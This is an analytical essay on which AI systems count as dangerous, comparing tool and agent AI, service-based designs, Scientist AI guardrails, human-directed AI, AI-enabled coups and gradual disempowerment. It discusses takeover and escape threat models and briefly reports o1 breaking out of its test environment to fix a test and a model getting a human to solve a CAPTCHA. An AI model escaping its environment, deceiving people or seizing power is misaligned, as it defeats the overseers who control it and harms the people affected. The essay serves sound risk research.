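A tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks for a user and pursues no objectives of its own. A program that translates contracts or predicts the shapes of proteins is a tool in this sense, however good it becomes. Tools can still do great harm. A medical program could recommend the wrong dose for millions of patients, and a person could use a tool to seize power.

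A definition of dangerous AI that includes tools covers more of the harm that AI can do, but it weakens the reason to expect the harm to be permanent, because a faulty tool won't try to stop people from switching it off. Leaving tools out keeps the argument about systems that resist correction.

Carlsmith excludes systems that do not seek power because, as his electrical grid example illustrates, the power they already have limits the harm they can do, and they will not defend it. He compares them to a nuclear plant that melts down, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the cleanup crew. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it threatened humanity's future.

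This is a good reason to expect most accidents with tools to stay limited, but it is weaker when people have already given a tool a lot of power. A false alarm from a program that interprets early-warning radar for a nuclear-armed state could cause irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking agents than nuclear waste is, because they copy themselves, although they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A tool that helped someone design a pathogen could therefore start a catastrophe that switching off the tool would not stop. Excluding tools suits Carlsmith's argument, which is about losing control of AI systems, but not an argument about every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

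### Karnofsky's tool mode

If developers could get everything they wanted from tools, they would have little reason to build the systems Carlsmith worries about. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed using tools this way in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that aimed to build a "Friendly" superintelligent agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part of the critique.

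His main example is Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick him into taking the first. Karnofsky compares the instructions of a tool and an agent:

- Tool: calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, then explain the calculation to the user.
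- Agent: calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, then carry out the action.

A tool and an agent can do the same calculation. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all modern software, and that it should be our default picture of how AGI would work. He stressed that a tool would have no wish to escape, unlike a hostile superintelligence locked in a box.

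He also answered the objection that an AI system that improves itself must become an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in an improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a better tool. Another objection was that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed and explain what further data would help. Developers could then let it collect some kinds of data by itself once experiments had shown that this was safe. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

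Karnofsky is right that a program can be skilled at finding the best action without taking it, so we can't infer dangerous agency from high intelligence alone. But he grants in his last answer that someone may build an agent even when a safer tool would do, and that possibility is enough for an argument about risk.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already argued that even an AI system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to gather and pick one useful answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't address the example of ordinary software. He had a point, because a program can search efficiently for a short route without wanting anything to happen on the roads. Its need to direct its own thinking does not give it a motive to control anything else.

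Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky includes a strong objection to Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would be a tool by default. He denied that software normally makes suggestions and waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. We notice the programs that do need our approval because they prompt us for it.

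Yudkowsky also thought that most of the difficulty was hidden in the instruction to explain the result. If Deep Blue advises a player to move a pawn, its reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even how the protein will fold. Users could ask only for plans they can understand, but then the program would need a standard for a good explanation. A program that chose explanations by how happy they made the user might end up persuading him to take drugs.

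*Tools versus agents* gives an example of what the user would have to check. An AI system asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any user would reject the first plan if the program described it in those words, but the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that the summary might leave out the drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

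These examples show that human approval is a weak safeguard when people can't evaluate what they are approving, but not that every tool will manipulate its users. Manipulation becomes a danger when a program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A program could instead score plans by what they would achieve if someone carried them out, then describe the best one according to fixed rules. It would have no incentive to make a bad plan sound good, since persuading the user would not improve the plan's score. It could still recommend a terrible plan by mistake, and the user might not notice.

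### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists tools alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns as types of AI, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises for a reading group. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. An oracle may be a tool with no goals or an agent permitted only to answer. The difference matters for safety because such an agent could use its answers to pursue its goals.

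Bostrom warns that these types do not differ in what they could ultimately achieve, because each could more or less imitate the others. For example, someone with a good oracle could ask it how to build a sovereign. Their order of safety is also less obvious than it seems, because an oracle that works exactly as intended does whatever its owner wants, and the owner may be a tyrant.

Grace suggests that the types vary along two dimensions. Goal-directedness is how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is how far people have a continuing say in what it does. We usually imagine a tool as having few goals and a lot of oversight, but a system with few goals can also have little oversight. She imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate, engaging science books without aiming at any particular result. Goal-directedness is the better guide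 for defining dangerous systems, because oversight depends on the people around the system, who can stop paying attention without the system itself changing.

Bostrom also argued that a tool might turn into an agent by itself, because a powerful search for solutions, or for ways of organising the system's own work, could find plans that involve gaining resources or evading its operators. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that this cannot happen in the way he describes. The paper calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it can produce a desire to eat whatever salad is nearby. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, has only the very unproductive desire to arrange the pieces in a winning position. That can produce a desire to move a certain pawn,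 but never a desire to make paperclips or even to find more opponents. The paper concludes that a specialised system can't turn itself into a general agent merely by getting better at its task.

This argument is persuasive about AlphaZero but much less reassuring about systems that developers keep training. The paper accepts that an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, can supply new desires, and further training is also an outside influence. A language model trained first to predict text and then to complete software projects could acquire a much more productive desire, such as getting the job done, even if its earlier desires did not produce it.

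### The case that tools lose

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument that tools will not last. He argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools economically and intellectually.

The economic argument concerns the person who has to approve each action. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If people account for a share *h* of the original time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

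$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading firm needs for each decision. Making its program ten times faster would make the firm's decisions only about 1.8 times faster, and no program could make them more than twice as fast. A rival without a supervisor would get the full tenfold speedup. But if people account for only a hundredth of the time, perhaps because they check in once a day, the process could still become up to a hundred times faster. The argument is therefore strong for trading and air defence, where even short delays matter, and weak for drug development, where a doctor's approval takes very little time compared with the trials.

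Human supervisors can also make results worse. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and eventually people did little besides prepare openings. Supervision may still be useful in other settings. A chess player's objective is fixed and everyone agrees on it, so a human who can't find better moves has little else to contribute. But a hospital might keep a doctor in charge because patients disagree about which risks are worth taking.

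Branwen's more ambitious argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. He also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also does not show how large the advantage is, and a small one might not be worth the risk.

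More importantly, many of the actions on his list take place inside the computer. For example, he counts it as a kind of action when neural networks use "attention mechanisms" to focus on the most relevant parts of their input. Attention makes the networks better, but it gives them no reason to want money or to avoid being switched off. Someone could accept his whole account of these internal choices and still believe that very intelligent systems don't need objectives in the outside world. His economic argument avoids this weakness, because customers pay for results in the outside world.

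*Tools want to become agents* adds a reason connected with planning. Suppose a tool has to find the best plan that its owner could carry out with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest helper the owner has, so the best plan will often put the tool in charge. This holds even if the tool doesn't want control. But the owner still has to accept the advice, so the argument explains why people would be tempted to turn tools into agents, but doesn't show that tools will turn themselves into agents.

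### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered a more detailed alternative to the single superintelligent agent. He observed that studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed starting from what AI developers do, which is research and produce systems that perform tasks. He called the eventual result comprehensive AI services, which together could do any task, including developing new services.

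Drexler replaces the self-improving machine in Good's intelligence explosion with many separate systems that speed up different parts of AI research, such as writing code, designing models and testing the results. Progress could become extremely fast without any single system improving itself or having that as a goal. Agents would be one kind of product among many that customers could buy.

Drexler shows that general ability does not have to belong to one agent, but his proposal is less convincing as a reason to exclude collections of tools from the dangerous class. Carlsmith describes a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen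 plan into tasks and assigns them. The combined system plans to raise the company's earnings because its designers built it to do so, even though no single part has that goal.

One advantage of the modular design is that people can perform some of the steps themselves. A human board could replace the system that judges whether plans are legal and ethical, and so keep a real check on the whole. But as the other parts become faster, the board will increasingly limit the speed of the whole, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the company will be under growing pressure to automate it as well.

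Drexler accepts that people could still build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone able to build an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, whether or not the AGI was made of tools. If so, a world of safe services would still need a way to deal with people who chose to build dangerous agents.

### Why developers might build agents, or not

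Carlsmith reviews this debate when he defends premise 2 of his argument, which says that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. He takes the opposite possibility seriously and gives several reasons why an automated economy might do without them:

- Many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness.
- Specialised systems are often more efficient, as specialised workers are in a factory, and may have less need for either property.
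- The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked at least one of the two properties, which may be a clue to what is economically useful.
- Developers may avoid APS systems because they are dangerous.
- Planning and awareness may give a system a claim to moral concern, which could also put some developers off.

He sets three pressures towards agency against these. The first is usefulness. Creating and selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require choosing actions for their results in a complicated world that allows little trial and error. A company that wanted AI to do such work would have to give it planning and strategic awareness or accept much less help from it.

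The second pressure comes from the available techniques, since training an agent may be the cheapest way to do a task that does not need one. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so people have an incentive to make them even though every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof table. In particular, it is hard to keep a system ignorant of how power works if its developers train it on a large part of the internet.

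The third is that agency might appear as a by-product of sophistication. A system trained only to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps it predict, and its developers might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems are not uniquely useful. He also warns against assuming that a machine will need whatever abilities people use for the same job. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that many people would have expected them to need.

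The three pressures call for different evidence. Sales figures can show whether customers want agents, but not whether agency appears without anyone intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does not separate these two questions. It says that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also describes an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Both are good examples of unexpected initiative, but in each case the testers had given the model a goal and a way to act, so it was already working as an agent. The examples show that agents find ways to reach a goal that their developers did not plan for, but they are little evidence of whether a program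 that only answers questions would start to act.

### What developers sold

By 2025, the leading companies were selling agents. That year, OpenAI released an agent that could operate a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for the whole company.

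Customers give these systems widely varying degrees of independence. In September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's models, found that 77% of the sampled business use through its programming interface was automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task instead of working on it with the model. Among users of its chatbot, the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. But delegating a task doesn't always mean using an agent, since a company that has a model translate ten thousand letters has automated the job with a tool.

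*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from ordinary users. People were asking for information or advice in about 49% of the messages, and in about 40% they wanted the model to produce something, such as an email or code. Most of these people were using ChatGPT as a tool.

In another study, published in February 2026, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or asked for something. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the program act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

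The figures support Carlsmith's claim about usefulness, especially in programming, and are strong evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default. They do not show that tools are disappearing. RAND, an American research organisation, has compared two extreme economies: a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which autonomous systems work at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. The economy of early 2026 was between the two, with many tools and a fast-growing number of agents that still worked mostly in short stretches.

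### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to keep the most capable systems as tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Instead of committing itself to its favourite theory, the system weighs them all:

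$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

Here *T* is one theory. The first factor is the theory's probability given the data, and the second is the answer's probability if the theory is true. Suppose the question is whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. One theory, with a probability of 70%, gives the drug a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory, with a probability of 30%, gives it a 20% chance. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

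The design is meant to keep the system from preferring one outcome to another. For given data and starting assumptions, the question has one correct probability, and training rewards the system for approaching it. A system that skewed its answer to influence the patient would be making an error. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat human writing as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy. If a thousand web pages praise a food supplement, the system should learn that a thousand pages praise it, and consider whether the manufacturer paid for them.

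The main objection is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent. A short program could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. Competitors could also ignore the proposal and build agents from the start, for the reasons Branwen gives. Bengio and colleagues respond partly by proposing to use their system, the Scientist AI, as a guardrail on other agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

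This addresses the problem of competition better than asking everyone to stop building agents, because companies could keep their agents and add the guardrail. It works only if the estimates are good in unfamiliar situations and the agent can't get around the check. The guarantee that a system has no preferences is also strongest when the system calculates the correct probabilities exactly. A real network only approximates them, so its developers would still have to find out whether its errors were random or biased.

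### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but narrow, and does nothing by itself. A chatbot can be general and fairly intelligent without much autonomy. Aguirre argues that tools with only one or two of these properties could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and better science, and that developers should not build systems with all three.

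His criterion is easier to apply than Carlsmith's, because examiners can observe how long a system works without help and how many kinds of tasks it can do. It leaves out strategic awareness, but a highly general and intelligent system would very probably understand the uses of power.

A serious objection is that a system can be dangerous without being general. The superhuman hacker that could not run a long project would not be general by most standards, but it could have all three of Carlsmith's properties. Aguirre replies by treating the properties as matters of degree. He would set stricter safety requirements for systems that are strong in more of them, so an autonomous hacker would face considerable scrutiny even though it fell outside the central danger zone.

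Autonomy creates another difficulty because it is much easier to add than intelligence or generality. A developer may need months and an enormous amount of computing power to train a capable general model, but only an afternoon to connect it to a program that lets it act. Aguirre would also limit the computing power that developers may use, which would stop some models from becoming capable enough to be dangerous when given autonomy. The safety of models below the limit would still depend on what people did with them after training.

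### A model in a loop

To see where a tool becomes an agent, suppose a café owner has a language model that answers questions. A programmer gradually adds to it without changing the model itself.

| Step | What the system can now do | Is it still a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model alone | Answers one question about coffee suppliers | Yes |
| 2. Internet access | Reads web pages that the owner chooses | Yes |
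| 3. Loop | Chooses its own searches, reads the results and continues until it has an answer | Yes, but it now plans |
| 4. Memory | Keeps notes from one question to the next | Yes, while the owner sets each question |
| 5. Permission to act | Emails suppliers and pays for orders without asking, in order to keep costs low | No |

The loop in step 3 lets the system detect that a price list is out of date, look for a newer one and change its approach if that fails. It chooses actions for their expected effects, so it probably meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. But its task is still bounded, and it stops when it has an answer. If it were also strategically aware and better than any human at a task that confers power, it would be an APS system and still be a tool in the ordinary sense. Someone who wants to exclude all tools therefore needs a narrower definition than Carlsmith's,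 perhaps one that also requires a lasting objective in the world.

A system with memory is still a tool, just as an encyclopedia with a bookmark is still an encyclopedia. But memory does remove an obstacle, because without notes the system could not carry out a plan that took longer than a single session.

In step 5 the owner stops asking questions and gives the system a standing objective and the means to pursue it. This crosses the line Karnofsky draws between reporting the best action and carrying it out. The system might now have a use for more money, control of the café's accounts and not being switched off in the middle of a negotiation. As with any other agent, whether it would seek these things depends on how strong its motives are and how likely it is to succeed.

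In practice the line is less clear. Some web pages place an order or delete a file when a program opens a link, so a system meant only to read could act by accident. The owner might also insist on approving every payment, then get used to clicking "yes" without looking. The system would then be acting on its own at step 5, even though it would still be set to ask first.

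## Systems made partly of people, and groups of systems

Many powerful systems combine people and machines, and a definition of dangerous AI has to specify which of them it covers. A human-extended system gets its abilities or agency partly from people. Examples include a firm, a person directing AI, and an enhanced or emulated human. A café owner who approves every payment without looking is still part of the system that runs her café, because she chose its goal and can stop it.

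In a footnote, Carlsmith counts agent-like bodies that consist centrally of people, such as nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, as "human", because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. He adds that this does not make them harmless.

### Corporations as superintelligences

Some people argue that corporations are already superintelligences, in which case the world has lived with dangerous artificial agents for centuries. They are right that corporations can do things no individual could, such as design and build an airliner. An aircraft manufacturer also plans years ahead and understands how a larger market share or a friendlier regulator would affect its profits. If we treat the manufacturer as one system, it meets all three APS conditions, and only Carlsmith's footnote excludes it from the class.

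Corporations also resemble misaligned AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce a single purpose. In many countries corporations have some of the legal rights of humans, such as the right to political speech in the United States, but nothing like a human conscience. Leggett argues that where regulation is weak, a company can even be legally obliged to harm people if that serves its shareholders.

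The comparison shows that an organisation can pursue a goal few of its members would endorse, but it does not show that organisations are superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and a large company is at best a group of that kind. Companies excel at work they can divide among many people, but ten thousand average chess players would probably still lose to a grandmaster. Hiring more staff does not make any employee think faster, either.

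A company also depends on people who can strike, resign or leak documents, and who need food and clean air. Humanity's survival alongside corporations is therefore weak evidence that it would survive systems without these restraints.

### A firm that replaces its staff

Those restraints could disappear gradually. Suppose a freight company starts replacing its employees with AI. If it automated its analysts, engineers and lawyers but kept its managers and directors, human ability would soon stop limiting much of what the company could do, but human values would still guide it. If it instead automated the managers and kept the drivers and warehouse staff, people might still hold nine out of ten jobs and limit how fast the company could load a lorry, but software would set the company's goals.

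Carlsmith's two reasons for calling a company human can therefore stop applying at different times, and counting employees is a poor way to check either. For a definition concerned with loss of control, guidance by human values matters more. The company with software managers is more worrying than the one with software engineers, even if it employs more people. A better test is whether people inside the company can understand and reverse its important decisions. A company whose board approves forecasts it cannot check would fail this test.

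Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give up strict human oversight, because firms that keep it would probably lose ground to those that don't.

### When a person supplies the agency

A tool AI has no objectives of its own, but it can serve its user's. Advanced capability may arrive well before reliable planning and strategic awareness. If so, a catastrophe could happen before any machine has all three properties, because a person could provide the planning and awareness and use a capable tool to carry out the plan.

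In the better-known version of Bostrom's paperclip story, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In a modified version, the machine is superb at organising production but lacks the strategic understanding to recognise what power is for. An ambitious person therefore breaks the takeover into steps the machine can perform, makes the decisions at critical moments, hides the operation from anyone who might interfere, and expands it as his power grows. The takeover leaves everyone else dead or permanently powerless.

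In a more realistic version, an intelligence agency has an AI system that is extraordinarily good at hacking and manipulation. Officials decide when to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the system carries out the operations. The Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked somewhat like this on a small scale. Its strategy came entirely from people, who spent years planning the attack.

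In both cases, the person and the tool together have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. It therefore looks as though they form an ordinary APS system whose parts happen to be in different places. Someone who thinks the distinction still matters can point to three differences:

- Prevention: police, treaties and access controls can stop a person from misusing a tool, while keeping dangerous objectives out of a machine is an unsolved technical problem.
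- Detection: a person and a tool have to exchange instructions and results, which may leave traces for investigators. A single system can do its planning internally.
- Scale: one person can direct only so many systems at once, while an autonomous system has no such bottleneck.

These differences justify separate safeguards, but they do not show that the combination falls outside the APS class. The points about detection and scale also suggest that the human-directed threat is easier to contain. The main argument for giving it priority is that it could arise years before machines can plan a takeover by themselves.

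A stronger reason to treat this case separately is that Carlsmith's argument is about unintended power-seeking, whereas the tool in the modified story does exactly what its user wants. Even if the pair counts as an APS system, the premises about alignment difficulty and unintended power-seeking give no reason to expect this outcome. Anyone who includes the pair among APS systems needs another argument about why people would want to take over and who could stop them.

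### Power concentration and coups

Toby Ord counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. One person's seizure of power would qualify only if somebody made it permanent, and many dictatorships have ended with the dictator's death.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In their definition of extreme power concentration, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

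Unequal access to AI could provide the initial advantage. A company or country might build a lead over years, gain one suddenly by using AI to improve AI, or seize control of systems that somebody else built. A few companies already make or control most of the necessary equipment. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These figures show that a few companies could deny others access to AI, but they are much weaker evidence that any of them could rule a country, since governments still control armies, courts and the land under the data centres.

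A ruler's ability to entrench himself depends on removing the people who could depose him. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might organise a coup. Loyal AI systems could do the work of these subordinates. If machines also replaced workers and soldiers, strikes and mutinies would become less effective. The ruler could also build his values into AI systems that continued to enforce them after his death.

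In this scenario the ambition is the ruler's, and the AI lets the ruler act on it without anyone's cooperation. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would never refuse. The obedience that protects the owner therefore makes the machine more dangerous to everyone else.

An obedient system belongs in Carlsmith's class if it has advanced capability, makes plans and understands power, because none of his conditions concerns whose purposes it serves. But his argument warns about misaligned APS systems, and this one does what its owner wants. A law on access to powerful AI should probably cover it, and should restrict the owner as well as the machine. Stead and Hobbs's definition would not help an inspector identify such a system in advance, because it describes what happens to society rather than any property of the AI.

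A human coup that uses AI is also hard to distinguish from an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* accepts that if AI systems seized a country on someone's orders and then gave him power, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter thinks the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. This seems right, since the officials best placed to supervise the AI would often be the ones most likely to stop the coup.

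### Enhanced and emulated people

Bostrom describes several paths to superintelligence, including AI, emulating a human brain on a computer, enhancing biological brains (for example by selecting embryos), connecting brains to computers, and improving the networks and organisations through which people think together. His definition of superintelligence covers an intellect produced by any of these paths, because it concerns what the intellect can do rather than what it is made of.

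Carlsmith's class contains only AI systems because his topic is AI. However, he says people should be just as cautious about creating biological agents much more intelligent than themselves, whether human or not.

Emulations are the hardest to classify. The emulated politician imagined earlier would no longer be limited to human abilities, and it would keep human values only as long as copying, editing and power did not change them. Carlsmith's reasons for exempting corporations would therefore not justify exempting it.

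A population of emulations might be stranger than any of its members. Kulveit and colleagues mention Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of emulated people that runs too fast for anyone else to compete in. Competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals, so these copies make up most of the population. Every worker's mind began as a human one, yet ordinary people have little economic influence.

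A biologically enhanced person seems less dangerous. A child from a selected embryo would take some twenty years to grow up and could not copy herself. Other people would have time to respond, and she would depend on them as much as any ambitious person does. Brain implants are a less clear case, because the software might gradually take over its owner's planning. One test would be to switch the implant off and ask whether the owner still agreed with the plans.

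Classifying emulations as dangerous raises a moral problem, because the case for moral concern about AI is especially strong for a mind modelled on a particular person's brain. A law that let officials switch off any system in the dangerous class might let them kill someone for being too capable.

### Harms that accumulate

A catastrophe might also come from many AI systems, none of which could cause it alone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

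She compares the gradual process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The two hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence could reach into every important part of society, becoming stronger as it did so. Ordinary AI systems affect particular areas, such as finance or the news, and the damage grows when problems in one area worsen problems in another.

Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040, and its figures are not forecasts. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and so much false material circulates that rational public debate is almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too distrusted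 and too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea without relying on much of what makes older arguments controversial. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. He argues that catastrophe is still possible if harms interact. Suppose a disinformation campaign alone would do 10 units of harm and a blackout alone would do 20. Together they might do 100, because people who distrust the authorities would ignore emergency instructions, so studying each problem separately would miss most of the danger.

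Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations were, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it gives little reason to expect the collapse to be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic's worst disruptions. Her case for a global catastrophe is therefore stronger than her case for an existential one. Bales claims only that the possibility is plausible enough to deserve further study. He deliberately leaves aside ways AI might reduce the same harms, such as by strengthening cyber defences.

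Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh answers that taking complexity seriously lets us identify what to monitor, including warning signs that a system is approaching a critical threshold. But she leaves open how to set those thresholds. Until someone does, regulators can't use her hypothesis to determine which additional AI product would push a system past its threshold, though it gives them a reason to watch sectors as a whole.

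### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a collapse, or even a crisis. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they argue that people have more influence because the systems cannot function without them. If AI replaced human labour and thought, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, and deliberate influence would become harder to exercise.

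Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Workers have received about 60% of the United States' national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of the country's output. If AI did most of the work and there were no large-scale redistribution, less money would reach ordinary people, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

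States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper compares a future state that lives off AI profits to countries that live off oil, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed all its followers used to die out with them, but it could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

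The remedies can create new problems. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. It would then matter more that the government kept acting in their interests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires an AI system to plot against people. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another because doing so is faster. Once the web can supply all its own needs, its companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

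*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk takes place in society after the AI has been built, and includes making sure people can still meet their needs.

A reader commenting on the online post about *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians could not win elections by promising to keep people fed. Kulveit and colleagues give a possible answer about shareholders when they note that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not be enough when growth is rapid. The example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute, since aristocrats who lost influence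 to factory owners did not generally go hungry. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. That could delay a political response, but it seems very unlikely to prevent one once people could no longer afford food, unless elections had already stopped mattering.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat technology as the main cause of social change and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society therefore slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political conflict, and differences between countries to redirect or reverse the process. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

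This is a little unfair, since both accounts include resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account, people resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit's group argues that competition will eventually displace those who resist. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit's group says when resistance would succeed, and Jedlička is right that this affects how likely the outcome is. Expectations can also speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to take over a profession will stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer humans to hire.

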